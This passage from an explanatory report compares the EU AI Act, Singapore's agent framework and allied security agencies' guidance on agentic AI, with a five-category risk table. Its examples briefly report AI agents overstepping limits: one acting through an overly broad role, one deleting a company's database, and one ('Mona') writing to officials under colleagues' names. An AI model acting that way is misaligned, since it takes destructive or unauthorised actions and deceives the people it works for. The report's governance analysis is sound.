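The third part covers technical controls, which apply from the agent's development through its daily use. Under the last part, people who use the agent should receive training and clear information about it. A shop manager who knows that an agent can move promotions may notice when a promotion disappears from the calendar.

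Nobody checks whether a company has done any of this, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. But a customer who sues over an agent's mistake might cite the framework as a published description of reasonable care, much as Air Canada had to answer for the care it took over its chatbot. Companies that deploy agents in Singapore would be sensible to record which parts they followed and why they left out the others.

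### The security agencies' five kinds of risk

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. The US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-signed it, according to CISA (2026). MeriTalk reports that the guidance is for developers, vendors and the organisations that operate agents. It treats agents mainly as a security problem.

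It sorts the risks into five categories. The table explains each with a case that the agencies didn't use.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | Kiro worked through an engineer's role that was too broad |
| Design and configuration | The way people set up the system leaves it exposed | PocketOS's backups sat on the same volume as its database |
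| Behavioural | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted | Mona wrote to officials under colleagues' names |
| Structural | Connections between agents and tools create or spread a failure | Eight coding agents wrote parts of a sepsis program that none of them tested whole |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace a decision or answer for it | Nobody saw the heater company's three changes as one plan |

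One incident can belong in several categories. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, involved privilege, configuration and the agent's behaviour. After a company finds the first cause, it can use the categories to check what else went wrong, a step that Knight Capital skipped.

The categories also need different people to handle them. A security team can narrow permissions and move backups, but it can't decide who should answer for a pricing plan. If a company hands the whole document to its security team, the accountability risks may get the least attention.

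The agencies' main advice is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices and tests have matured. They tell companies to plan for this by "prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*. That headline overstates the case, since the agencies called their guide *Careful Adoption* and a company can follow it while using many agents.

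Taken literally, though, the advice is too strict for ordinary purchasing. Suppose the second heater supplier offered to extend free cancellation from one day to three for an extra $1 a heater, or $4,000 on the whole order. Cancelling after the free period costs $45,000, so the extension is worth buying only if the company expects to cancel more than about one in eleven such orders during the two extra days. If its agent's orders need cancelling less often than that, the company should keep the $4,000. The advice was plainly right for PocketOS's database, because delaying a deletion does almost no harm and the loss could have ended the business.

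If a company can cap its possible loss, managers can treat reversibility as insurance and weigh its cost against the risk. The agencies' order of priorities is right when the loss can't be capped, as with a main database or a letter to a regulator.

### The three compared

| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework | Allied agencies' guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Nobody by law; it advises organisations that deploy agents | Nobody by law; it advises developers, vendors and operators |
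| When a person must approve | Before acting on a remote biometric match; otherwise people must be able to override and stop the system | At checkpoints for significant or irreversible actions | No legal requirement; reversibility and containment come before efficiency |
| What the company must log | The system's automatic logs, for at least six months | No legal minimum | No legal minimum, though untraceable decisions are an accountability risk |
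| What happens on breach | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, from December 2027 for Annex III | No penalty, but other laws still apply | No penalty, but other laws still apply |

A company can follow all three texts at once because they seldom contradict each other. They differ most in what triggers oversight, which in the EU is the agent's purpose and in the other two depends more on what the agent can access and whether someone can undo its actions.

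These tests can give opposite results. A manager can reverse a change to one worker's shift in a minute, but an agent that makes such changes according to workers' behaviour is high-risk in the EU. The heater order becomes expensive to reverse after a day, but it isn't high-risk under the EU's rules. An international company needs both tests, because using only the EU's list would lead it to oversee shift changes more closely than spending, and using only Singapore's checkpoints might lead it to miss a pattern in a series of small decisions about people, such as Luna's job offers.

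Singapore's framework and the EU's rules also conflict over human approval. A company might satisfy Singapore's framework by having a manager approve every dismissal that an agent recommends. In the EU, that approval wouldn't change the agent's risk class, and the company would also have to show that the manager understood the recommendation and could reject it. A multinational that writes one global procedure should therefore base the section on hiring and dismissal on the EU's rules.

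The texts may also conflict when an agent misbehaves. Containment is a reason to cut off its access at once, while the EU's requirement of a safe state may be a reason to let it finish or undo what it has started. Stopping immediately is usually better for payments, because an unpaid invoice can wait until tomorrow, but it may be worse when a rota is only partly changed. Managers should choose for each process in advance, since whoever has to stop the agent won't have time to compare official documents.

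### Whether any of them works

There seems to be no published evidence that any of the three has reduced the harm agents do. The EU's high-risk duties haven't started, and the two sets of guidance are less than a year old. If companies that follow the guidance turn out to have fewer incidents, the guidance may not be the cause, because careful companies are more likely to follow it. Researchers could get a better answer by comparing each company's incident rate before and after it adopted the guidance, or by comparing companies that adopted it at different times for reasons unrelated to how careful they are.

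The EU's incident reports should provide some data from December 2027, but only on high-risk systems. The reports would probably not cover another deletion like the one at PocketOS. Governments that want to know how often business agents fail will have to collect reports on purchasing, finance and IT agents too, at least in anonymous form.

Evidence supports some of the individual measures, especially narrow permissions. Human approval has a much poorer record, as Anthropic's experiment with professional testers showed, yet the EU and Singapore both rely heavily on people. The EU has one advantage, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. An authority could therefore ask a company what share of an agent's mistakes its reviewers catch, and investigate if it had no answer.
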